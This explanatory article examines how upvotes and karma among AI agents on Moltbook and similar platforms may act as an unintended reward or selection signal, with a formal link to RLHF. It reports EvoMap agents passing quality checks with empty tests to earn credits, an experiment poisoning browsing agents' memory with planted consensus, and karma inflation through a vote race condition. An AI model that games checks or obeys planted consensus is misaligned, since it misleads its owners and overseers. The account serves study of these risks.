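# Peer approval among AI agents as an unintended training and selection signal

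## What is peer approval among AI agents, and where does it occur?

Peer approval among AI agents is the upvotes, likes, reposts, follows and approving replies they give to one another's output. It is most visible on Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents, where it runs in a loop that can repeat many times before any person looks at it. An agent reads a page of the forum's feed and writes a post of its own, for instance about a coding problem. Other agents come across the post on their next visits, and some upvote it while a few comment. The site turns those votes into a score, and a feed that ranks by score moves the post towards the top. An agent that arrives an hour later therefore reads this post before most of the thousands of others from the same day, and writes its own next post with the popular one still in its context.

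This resembles a standard way of training language models, in which answers that raters like become more common. How close the resemblance is depends on how agents read, remember and vote.

An *AI agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and memory, so that it can act without a prompt for each step. Its *context window* is the text the model can take in at one time, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever its tools have fetched. When a session gets too long for the window, the software typically summarizes the older part. *Agent memory* is what carries over from one session to the next, usually text files that the agent writes and the software later loads into the window.

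*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers usually collect a smaller number of human comparisons and train a separate *reward model* to predict them. The reward model scores each answer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with higher scores. The score is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for what developers want. It can differ from what they want, as when raters prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. An upvote from another agent may also be a proxy, but it is much less clear what it stands in for.

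### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 (some researchers date its creation to the 27th). Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted his agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent built a site where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind."

The design follows Reddit's. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, reply in threads, vote posts and comments up or down, subscribe to communities and follow other agents. Officially, humans only watch. Approval is measured by a post's score, which comes from its votes, and by an agent's karma. Karma is a running total that rises by one with each upvote and falls by one with each downvote, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). The homepage has also shown a leaderboard based on karma.

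Agents access the site through an API (an interface for programs), which returns a post's text together with its numbers. One response reproduced in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) contains a post's title, its 248 upvotes and a karma figure of 337,279. An agent that fetches posts this way receives each post's vote count in the same block of text as the post. It can also choose the order in which posts arrive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list three rankings (Hot, New and Top) in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, a security study of personal agents, and note that a community's owner and moderators can pin or feature posts regardless of votes.

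Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. A Meta spokesperson highlighted the site's "always-on directory" as a new way to connect agents.

The forum's size depends heavily on whether one counts accounts, verified accounts or the people behind them. Registration takes a single API call, so the totals grew quickly. Simon Willison, a software developer who described the site in its first days, saw its counter at 32,912 agents. Within weeks the site claimed more than 1.5 million, and by June 2026 nearly 2.9 million, of which it listed about 207,000 as verified by a human owner. The security firm Wiz, which found the site's database exposed in February, traced the first 1.5 million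 accounts to roughly 17,000 people, an average of 88 accounts each.

Far fewer accounts have ever written anything than have registered. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026 and found that 184,909 agents had written them, around 6% of the June registration figure. Most of these agents came early, since a separate crawl, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), had already counted 175,036 by 29 March. Most have also left, since the number of agents active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has fallen to less than a tenth of that.

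The forum is still running. At the start of October it received roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time. Comment totals can overstate activity, since about half of the comments that De Marzo and colleagues stored were on a small set of posts that spam bots had flooded. Counts of active agents are too low because they leave out agents that vote but never write. Even so, the voters behind a Moltbook score from autumn 2026 probably number in the thousands.

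### How an OpenClaw agent takes part

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's machine, connects to messaging apps, and relies on a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. These agents manage calendars or write code for their owners, and Moltbook is a side activity.

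The owner shapes the agent through a few text files. One holds its persona, another describes the owner, and an optional one holds its memory. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that none of these files has to state what kind of content the agent likes. So when such an agent upvotes a post, the preference usually comes from the underlying model, the persona, or whatever else is in the context window.

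To have an agent join Moltbook, its owner sends it a link to a skill file, a document of instructions that the agent downloads and keeps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this file directs the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a list of recurring tasks. The new task tells the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit. The agent then checks the feed, may comment or post, and stops until the next heartbeat. The owner confirms the account by email and a post on X.

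The checklist sits on the platform's server, so whoever runs the platform can change the routine of every participating agent by editing one file. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files and found six changes between the end of January and early March. One of these changes, around 1 March, made upvoting a step in the checklist. The skill file had always recommended upvoting good posts, but scores from Moltbook's first month come from agents whose routine did not include voting.

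Owners and researchers can also write their own routines. The routine in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) has the agent fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interest it, upvote everything it finds interesting, and follow any agent whose content it has upvoted several times. After each post or comment, the agent may also have to solve an arithmetic problem written in garbled text, a check Moltbook introduced in February to keep humans out.

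That barrier is weak, because a person can give the puzzle to a model, and the site cannot verify that an account acts on its own. *Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the site's first days, sensibly guesses that some owners let the agent post whatever it wants, some give it a topic, and some dictate the text, but that there are too many comments, arriving too fast, for people to be behind all of them. Most votes are probably automatic for the same reason, though nobody can confirm whether a particular vote was.

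In the January 2026 version of OpenClaw that Zhang and colleagues examined, the heartbeat ran in the same session as the owner's conversation with the agent. Moltbook posts fetched in the background, along with their scores, were therefore still in the context window when the owner next asked for help, and the owner normally saw none of them.

### Other settings

Chirper.ai, which is older than Moltbook, resembles X, but every user is a language model with a short invented biography. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents from April 2023 to May 2024. At each step, an agent can choose from actions that include liking or disliking a post, following another agent, and looking up what is trending. Approval also enters an agent's memory, because the platform keeps a brief text summary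 of past encounters so that the agent can recall whether its dealings with another account went well or badly (*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, 2026).

Researchers also build private platforms, which let them control what each agent sees. In *Y Social* (2024), the software shows an agent a post and prompts it to answer YES, NO or NEUTRAL, then uses a similar prompt to have it decide whether to follow or unfollow the author. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) assigns each agent a name, age, gender and education, shows it a simulated Twitter feed, and lets it like, comment, repost or follow. These agents approve of posts because they are prompted to react as a person would, so their likes partly imitate human likes. Likes on Moltbook are also imitation to some degree, since language models learn much of how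 they behave on forums from Reddit.

Peer approval also occurs in ordinary work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained to act as a small company. One agent serves as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files, review each other's work, and can react to each other's posts on a shared message board. During training, the share of runs that contained a review rose from 40% to 67%. The whole group receives the same reward, based on the result of the task, so a favourable review brings no reward by itself. But if groups that review or approve in a certain way tend to get better results, training strengthens that habit along with everything else the successful groups did.

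### What votes might change

Discussions of agent platforms often conflate three claims about the effect of votes. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true even if the others are false.

Votes change which posts an agent sees only if the agent reads a feed ranked by score. An agent following the routine in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* requests the newest posts, so upvotes don't affect which posts it sees. At most, they change the number shown beside each post.

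*Votes change what agents do.* In this case, the votes enter an agent's context window or memory, and the agent then writes or acts differently than it would have without them. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. One early Moltbook post that Astral Codex Ten mentions, in which an agent analysed what the top ten posts had in common, looks like an attempt at this.

An experiment supports part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues built a private replica of Moltbook, planted false information in it, and later questioned agents that had browsed there. Signs of social credibility, above all an appearance of consensus, had the most influence on whether the false information affected an agent's answers. In the worst condition, it misled agents 61% of the time. When agents saved notes in the routine way, the false information entered long-term memory at rates of up to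 91%. So approval attached to a statement can change how an agent treats it. The experiment did not address whether an agent that wins upvotes for a certain kind of post goes on to write more of that kind.

Limited memory is probably the main obstacle to agents adjusting to peer approval. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. OpenClaw provides memory files, but they are optional, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* notes that they seldom hold a full history of what the agent has read. An agent that keeps no record of its posts' scores would have to look them up again before adjusting to them. Its owner may respond to the scores instead, by rewriting the persona file of an agent that nobody upvotes or by copying one that does well.

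An upvote on Moltbook does not change the weights of the models that run there. Votes can affect a later model's weights only if a developer trains it on text from the platform and the votes influenced which posts exist or which ones the developer keeps. The text is easy to get. De Marzo and colleagues publish a continuously updated copy of their crawl, and the dataset that Zerhoudi and colleagues released includes posts' scores. Astral Codex Ten expected AI companies to think hard before putting any of it into training data, but added that it could spread in other ways. In *Avalon-M1*, by contrast, the agents react to one another during training, which routinely changes the weights.

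In all of these settings, "unintended" means that nobody chose the votes as a training target. Moltbook deliberately collects votes to rank posts, and since March its checklist for agents has included voting. But in RLHF, a developer decides that ratings will shape the model, chooses the raters and writes guidelines for them. No one made those decisions for Moltbook, where the stated purpose was leisure and where Zerhoudi and colleagues found no token or other reward for taking part. Zarov and colleagues did choose a training target, the result of the shared task, and any effect of their agents' approval of one another on the weights comes through that result.

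## How can votes act as a reward when nobody trains on them?

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely, by adjusting the model's weights. A behaviour can also become more common without any change to the weights. If agents see popular posts more often and write a little like what they have read, the popular way of writing spreads. The same happens if owners copy the instructions of popular agents. Both are cases of *selection*, a change in how common behaviours are because agents or people show, copy or keep some of them more than others.

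Votes among agents could contribute to selection in five ways: through ranked feeds, agents' own memory files, the copying of successful agents, the filtering of training data, and training on the votes themselves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Ranked feeds

Moltbook's skill file lists four ways to sort posts (hot, new, top and rising). Comments appear with the most upvoted first unless the agent requests another order. An agent can also request a personal feed of posts from communities it subscribes to and accounts it follows. Votes affect this feed indirectly. When an agent upvotes a post, the site's response includes the author's name and whether the agent already follows them, and the skill file recommends following accounts after upvoting or commenting on a few of their posts. One upvote can therefore help lead the voter to see much more from the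 same author. The file's summary of actions describes upvoting as "Reward good content".

What an agent reads then affects what it writes, because a language model produces text that fits its context window. ChatBotKit, a company that hosts AI agents, has a public log of one agent going through the whole sequence. The agent had instructions to vote and write a new post. It scanned the top 15 posts in the hot feed and noted that three accounts, with 68,000 to 107,000 karma each, dominated them. It called the leading genre "performed epistemic humility", meaning polished posts about how unreliable their author is. It then drafted a post that made fun of the genre, and described its own draft as transparently desperate for upvotes. The post never appeared, because the agent's owner had not finished setting up the account.

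This is one run of one agent, so we can't infer from it how often such things happen. But we can see each step, because the hot ranking determined which 15 posts the agent read, and those posts determined what it wrote about. The draft was a parody, which shows that posts can influence an agent without the agent imitating them.

### Memory files

An agent could also respond to its own scores. Suppose it notices that its long confessional posts get upvotes and its coding tips do not, and it writes this down in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. The note would then influence what it writes in later sessions.

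OpenClaw has everything this requires. Its agents can edit their own persona and memory files, and according to *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), they often write the summary of their history themselves. Lewis uses the word autoreflection for systems that observe their own conditions, draw conclusions from them and write the results back into their configuration, and gives three Moltbook agents from the site's first twelve days as examples. Reflexion, a method from 2023, is an engineering precedent in which an agent writes a critique of its failed attempt at a task and reads the critique before trying again. A post's score could replace the task result.

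Material from the feed does reach these files. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, planted false information that agents read while browsing influenced their answers in a new session in up to 76% of cases. This happened partly because a language model decides what to save before the software shortens a long conversation. But the planted information was about software, finance and academic references, not how the agents' own posts had performed.

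On Moltbook, agents mostly seem not to notice votes, or at least not to act on them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' next posts were no closer to their earlier successes than to their failures. Many agents may never check how their posts were received, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads.

### Copying agents and instructions

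Owners can also select agents. Someone who runs five agents may keep only the one with the most karma, or paste its persona file into the others. The agent doesn't need memory for this to work, and the effect could be quite powerful because a person can copy a whole style at once. It is also hard to study, because the persona file is on the owner's machine, where researchers who crawl the forum can't see it change.

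A public example is EvoMap, a network where agents share instruction sets for solving problems. EvoMap's *What is GEP* says that assets compete through natural selection and that agents can "inherit" proven ones without retraining. A composite score, the GDI, determines which assets other agents can find. Its official formula gives 35% of the weight to an asset's intrinsic quality, 30% to usage, 20% to social signals such as reviews, and 15% to freshness, so peer approval helps determine what agents copy.

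In practice, that share appears to matter little. For *Behind EvoMap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million assets from 128,000 agents over 47 days. Agents never reused 98% of the assets. An asset's rank depended largely on what its own agent reported about it at publication. More than 84% of approved assets had passed the quality check with empty tests, such as a command that only prints a message. Agents earned credits when the network promoted an asset, whether or not anyone used it, which gave them a reason to produce assets in bulk.

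However, the few assets that agents did pick up spread widely, and those on common topics averaged about 650 calls each. EvoMap therefore shows that selection among agents' instructions can be strong without any training, but also that the score used for selection can come to depend on whatever is easiest to inflate.

### Votes as a filter on training data

Developers have already used forum votes to choose training data, although the voters were human. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford et al., 2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, describes a dataset called WebText, which contains about 8 million web documents. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, treating karma as a readily available sign that people had found the page worthwhile. The users who voted on these posts did not know they were also choosing training data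 for a language model.

A threshold like this works as selection. If 10% of the pages in one style clear it and 5% of the pages in another do, the first style's share doubles relative to the second. The model then trains on the pages that cleared it by predicting the next word, as usual, and never receives a score.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compiled the Stanford Human Preferences dataset to train reward models. It contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments that reply to the same question, and labels the comment with more votes as the preferred one. Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so the dataset only includes pairs in which the preferred comment was not the earlier one.

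Anyone who wanted to do the same with Moltbook could use existing public data. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft et al., 2026) lists five Moltbook datasets besides its own, some with raw posts and some with only networks or agent histories. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad et al., 2026) contains 2.6 million posts from 78 days under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The crawl behind *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and contains about 93% of the posts that Moltbook reported at the time.

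I know of no public evidence that any AI lab trains its released models on these archives. Labs seldom publish a full list of their training data, so this is only weak evidence that none of them does. Posts could also enter training data through a general crawl of the web. Brach and colleagues point out that Moltbook posts link to Moltbook more than to any other site, with over 13,000 such links in twelve days, and crawlers find pages by following links.

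In the same paper, Brach and colleagues tested the effect of such data by further training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 36.6% to 18.7% in the heaviest of three training settings. In the control, the same amount of training on Reddit posts lowered accuracy to 21.4%. Alignment scores, which another model assigned, fell in a similar pattern for both. Most of the damage thus seems to come from training on forum posts in general.

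The experiment used all posts regardless of score, so it does not test votes as a filter. In practice, developers would probably filter the posts, because so much of the material is poor. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) rated only 14.1% of the posts in its sample as good enough for fine-tuning, and a third of them were exact duplicates. But a developer might use a quality classifier instead of votes, and peer approval would then have almost no effect through this route.

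### Training on the votes themselves

Finally, a developer could use agents' votes as the reward, either by fitting a reward model to them or by rewarding the model during training for the karma it receives. Researchers have trained models on the approval of simulated audiences in experiments, but there is no public example of training on Moltbook's votes.

Comments would be a poor source of preference pairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of Moltbook comments had no upvotes, so few pairs of replies would have a clear winner. Posts have more votes, but two posts seldom answer the same question. A developer who used such pairs would also be training on the votes, so only the labelling would still be unintended.

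### Selection gives the same result as a reward

Votes can be called a reward, even though most of these routes involve no reward function, because repeated selection and reward maximization give exactly the same result in a simple model.

Suppose that posts come in styles, and let p₀(x) be the share of posts in style x at the start. In each round, selection multiplies every style's share by its approval w(x), a positive number, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After n rounds,

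pₙ(x) = p₀(x) · w(x)ⁿ / Zₙ

where Zₙ is the rescaling factor. Only the ratios between approvals matter, since doubling w for every style changes nothing.

RLHF starts from a different problem. It looks for a distribution of outputs q that earns a high average reward r and stays close to what the model produced before. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = Σ q(x) · ln[q(x) / p₀(x)]

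which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. RLHF then maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where β, the weight of the penalty, sets how expensive it is to move away from the starting point.

Now let the reward be the logarithm of approval, r(x) = ln w(x), and let β = 1/n. Using the formula for pₙ, one can rewrite the objective as

J(q) = (1/n) · [ln Zₙ − KL(q ‖ pₙ)]

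The first term in the brackets does not depend on q. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals pₙ. So J is largest exactly when q = pₙ. Selection for n rounds therefore produces the distribution that would be optimal under RLHF if a developer had chosen ln w as the reward and 1/n as the penalty weight. Each additional round corresponds to a weaker penalty.

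The equivalence depends on two assumptions. The first is that approval stays fixed, so the formula fails if agents tire of a style once it is widespread. The second is that selection only reweights existing styles, so a style with a share of zero stays at zero until some agent tries it.

In an invented example, style A makes up 80% of posts and style B 20%, and B earns twice as much approval per post. The ratio of B to A starts at 1 to 4 and doubles each round, so B's share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and, after four rounds, 80%. An RLHF run with a reward of ln 2 for B, zero for A, and a penalty weight of 1/4 would also end at 80%.

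This version assumes that agents take their style entirely from the feed, which is surely false. A Moltbook agent brings its own habits from the underlying model and the persona file. So let it take only a fraction c of its style from the feed and the rest from those habits, which would produce B 20% of the time. If B's current share is p, its share of the feed after weighting by votes is 2p/(1+p), and the next round's share is

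p′ = (1−c) · 0.2 + c · 2p/(1+p)

B no longer takes over completely unless c is 1. It settles at a level that depends on c:

| Fraction of style taken from the feed (c) | Share at which B settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 21.5% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 84% |
| 1 | 100% |

The same votes have almost no effect on the forum at c = 0.1 and a large effect at c = 0.9. When B is rare, voting roughly doubles its share of the feed and agents pass on a fraction c of that, so each round multiplies B's share by about 2c. If c is below one half, this factor is less than one, and B would fade unless agents' own habits kept resupplying it. Above one half, approval alone can sustain B. At c = 0.9, B's share would settle near 80% even if agents almost never wrote that way unprompted.

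To predict the outcome, one therefore needs to know both what agents upvote and how much of their behaviour they take from what they read.

### Retraining on what people picked

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for models that learn from their own selected output. Its motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model that trains on JourneyDB therefore learns from users' favourites, although the users enlarged them only to get a better copy.

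In the mathematical version, the current model generates K candidates, and a user picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r measures how much users like it. The next model trains on the picks, and the cycle repeats. As K grows very large, each round multiplies the share of every output by eʳ and rescales, which is the selection rule above with w = eʳ. Ferbach and colleagues also conclude from this that t rounds of retraining are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. With a finite K, no output's share can grow more than K-fold in a round, so a small K slows the process.

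Their main theorem shows that when a model trains only on picked samples, the average of eʳ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to how much eʳ varies between outputs. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, meaning those users liked most, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

The theorem requires that a maximum reward exists and that the starting model already produces outputs that reach it with some probability. It also requires that each new model can match the selected data perfectly and that users' tastes stay the same throughout. Real models and users meet these last two conditions only roughly, so the theorem is better read as showing the direction in which selection pushes models than as a forecast of total collapse.

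Adding data that nobody selected weakens the pressure. Let c now be the fraction of each round's training data that comes from picked samples, with the rest from a fixed reference such as real images. Average eʳ still ends up higher than in the reference data. But if c is less than 1/K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed KL distance of the reference, however many rounds follow. The reasoning behind this threshold is the same as in the example with styles A and B. Selection can multiply an output's share by at most K, so if less than 1/K of the data passes through selection, approval alone cannot increase that share.

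They also tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 that a simulated user had picked. When this user preferred aeroplanes, they crowded out the other nine classes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, which is closer to the situation on a forum, the simulated user preferred the images an image classifier was most confident about, regardless of class. The class proportions still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When picked images made up only a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose for a time and then levelled off.

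*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) relaxes the earlier assumption that all users share one taste, and also lets users choose inconsistently. Selection still raises the average reward, but without reference data, a small change in what users like can lead to a very different final model. With a finite K and a picked fraction below 1/K, the process converges to a single stable outcome. But in experiments with deliberately hostile picks, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

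The size of c determines how much of this applies to agents' votes. Brach and colleagues count about 23 million words in the posts from Moltbook's first twelve days, while the text used to train a large model contains trillions. In general pretraining, Moltbook would be a tiny fraction of the data, and its votes would have a small effect at most. Someone who fine-tunes a small model on the forum's top posts, has it post there, and repeats the process would be much closer to the conditions of the theorem.

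### Approval can shape agents that do not want it

None of these calculations contains a term for what an agent wants. This is easy to forget because a reward is ordinarily something one hopes to get, and talk of agents "chasing karma" suggests a motive.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that even in reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it and is not necessarily a goal the agent pursues. Turner imagines a person training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is presumably processing things like trash and cans at those moments, so the button strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and put it away. If the AI later learns that the button exists, it has no particular reason to press it, since thoughts about the button never came before a reward.

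Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that like red objects do just as well as agents that like reward. One objection is that an agent that wants reward should get the most, so training should select for it. By the same reasoning, Turner replies, humans should care most about reproducing, since evolution selected for reproductive success, but they care far more about food, friends and status than about the number of their descendants.

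The argument also applies to Moltbook. An agent can write confessional essays because the feed was full of them, or because its owner copied the persona of an agent that wrote them. The essays can then collect upvotes and spread further without the agent considering its karma. Asking an agent whether it cares about upvotes would therefore be a poor test of whether upvotes shape what agents write.

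Turner himself states some limits to his conclusion. A later note restricts the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that includes those then common in RLHF. He allows that an agent may come to value reward to some extent. He also says he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. That gap matters here because language models have read many forum posts by people who wanted upvotes, and they can produce the same behaviour without any reinforcement, as the agent in ChatBotKit's log did when it drafted its plea for attention. So some agents on Moltbook probably do write *for* approval, in the sense that text about getting upvotes precedes and guides what they post, though selection by votes doesn't depend on this.

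### Where the analogy with reward fails

The votes are noisy and often uninformative. In the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected up to 9 March, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, and downvotes came to less than 1% of upvotes. The number of upvotes barely correlated with simple features of a post (0.06 for its length and 0.02 for whether it contained a link). The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. If every style gets nearly the same approval, w is nearly constant and selection can barely favor one style over another.

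Even noisy votes could still act as a reward. In Zhao and colleagues' model, inconsistent choices average out as long as some outputs remain more popular overall. Length and links are also crude measures that could easily miss a preference for a certain tone or topic.

Votes also lack *credit assignment*, the step in reinforcement learning that works out which decisions to strengthen. In RLHF, the training algorithm makes the particular words in well-rated answers more probable and those in poorly rated answers less probable, over many thousands of comparisons. A Moltbook upvote applies to a whole post, and the platform doesn't calculate whether the argument, the title or the time of day led to it. An agent or owner that imitates a popular post has to guess, and will usually copy some features that had nothing to do with its success. Selection can still separate the features that matter from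 those that don't, but only if many posts vary in many ways and the votes are informative. It is likely to be much slower than training.

The biggest difference from RLHF is that the weights of the underlying models are frozen. Each round of RLHF builds on a model that the previous round changed, whereas a new agent on Moltbook arrives with the same habits as the first one. An existing agent falls back on those habits once the popular posts have left its context window, unless it or its owner has written something down. In the example with styles A and B, these unchanged habits are the term that pulls B back towards 20% in every round. The pull goes away only if what spread on the forum enters a later model's training data and changes the habits that agents start with.

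## What do AI agents upvote?

Votes can only select for something if agents approve of some kinds of posts more than others. Moltbook's votes are a poor guide to whether they do, because most posts and nearly all comments get none. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data from the site's first 40 days, 1.3 million posts received about 3.2 million upvotes, an average of 2.4 each. Downvotes are much rarer, and only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had one. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes.

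Without downvotes, a low score can mean that agents disliked a post, had no opinion of it or never saw it. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier to find toxic, manipulative and malicious content. The ten authors who produced the most of it had 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, but they wrote so much that they averaged roughly 0.3 upvotes per item. The upvote total therefore doesn't show that agents like such content. Agents mostly ignored what these authors wrote, though they almost never downvoted it.

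Karma is distributed extremely unequally among agents. Its Gini coefficient is 0.935, though another passage of the same paper gives 0.966. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The median karma is 1 and the mean is 29.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes carry no signal of quality, but they did not measure quality directly. Their evidence is the near-zero correlation of upvotes with length and links, and a linear correlation can easily miss a relationship when most scores are zero and a few are in the thousands. Longer posts were much more likely to get any response. Only 17% of posts with up to ten words got one, compared with 85% of those with 500 or more. Much of that gap may be due to spam, since about 40% of all posts in the data were short automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens. Agents probably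 do distinguish these commands from essays, so their responses carry a little information about quality.

Instructing agents to vote seems to have changed little at first. After upvoting became a step in the checklist around 1 March, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover only four days after the change, so a slower effect is possible.

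### Upvotes and the size of a discussion

On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments as another has only about six times as many upvotes on average, compared with roughly ten times as many on Reddit. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that average upvotes on Moltbook grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, and this relationship holds well beyond the launch period.

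It is still unknown why the exponent is below 1. Agents may comment because their instructions tell them to and seldom vote, but if they were equally reluctant to vote everywhere, every discussion would lose the same proportion of its upvotes and the exponent would stay at 1. De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations and rejected them all. Downvotes are too rare to matter, at 0.31% of votes. Upvotes don't stop arriving much earlier than comments, since after one day a post has more than 98% of its three-day total of both. The exponent also stays below 1 among posts whose authors have similar standing, and disagreement in the comments does not reduce upvotes.

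In the same tests, an author's karma predicts a post's upvotes better (rank correlation 0.48) than the number of comments does (0.32). Four measures of the author's standing on the platform together explain 25% of the variation in upvotes (on a logarithmic scale), while the number of comments explains 16%. Adding six features of the comments' text, such as how often they agree or ask a question, raises that 16% by less than one percentage point.

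The six features describe the replies, not the post itself, so this result doesn't show that agents vote for names rather than content. Karma is also a partly circular predictor, because an author's total can include votes on the post in question. An author may have high karma because agents like its posts, because many followers see them, or because someone forged the votes.

### Were the top scores genuine?

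In early February, a post by an account called SelfOrigin reached the top of Moltbook's leaderboard. In it, the account predicted that the post would become number one, apologized for tricking agents into upvoting it, and congratulated them on joining a "distributed reinforcement learning experiment". Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments. They attribute the post's success to agents being optimized to engage with confident, direct claims, such as its prediction that it would reach number one.

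The score probably wasn't genuine, so it is weak evidence that agents approved of the post because it said they would. According to The AI Times, a news site, SelfOrigin was among those who had demonstrated how to inflate karma with a race condition. This is a timing flaw in which many votes reach a server at once, and each passes the check for an earlier vote before the server has recorded any of them. The crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues also casts doubt on the score, because the highest among its 1.3 million posts is 7,858, less than a third of SelfOrigin's. Either Moltbook had corrected or removed the largest scores by the time of the crawl, or the crawl missed the most popular posts.

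Other totals from the launch are just as implausible. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that two authors had 44% of all upvotes, and one of them, an account called osmarks, had 588,759. When Wiz looked at the exposed database three days after launch, the account KingMolt had 18 followers and a karma of 502,223, about 2.7 times the number of agents that have ever posted or commented on the site.

People could also have edited votes and karma directly. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database accepted changes from anyone on the internet, which Wiz confirmed by altering a live post. The database also exposed the agents' credentials, and 404 Media reported that anyone could use them to take control of an agent and post as it. Moltbook closed the last of these gaps on 1 February. Wiz writes that the exposure raises questions about votes and karma from that period, but Wiz did not show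 that anyone had forged them this way.

The highest scores from the launch are therefore nearly useless as evidence of what agents like. Later scores are more believable, partly because they are small. Among posts with at least one comment and one upvote in De Marzo and colleagues' data, the median is about four upvotes. But someone with a few spare accounts can easily double a score this low.

### Human involvement in posts and votes

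People were also behind some of the posts that made Moltbook famous. Fortune reported that conversations in which agents plotted human extinction appeared to be largely fake. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any moment. For each of 7,807 authors, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li takes a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human prompting. About 27% of authors were below 0.5, and 37% were above 1.

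Li then traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each. Claims of consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. Hostility to humans began with an account in the middle range, and the accounts that started the other two themes had posted too little to classify.

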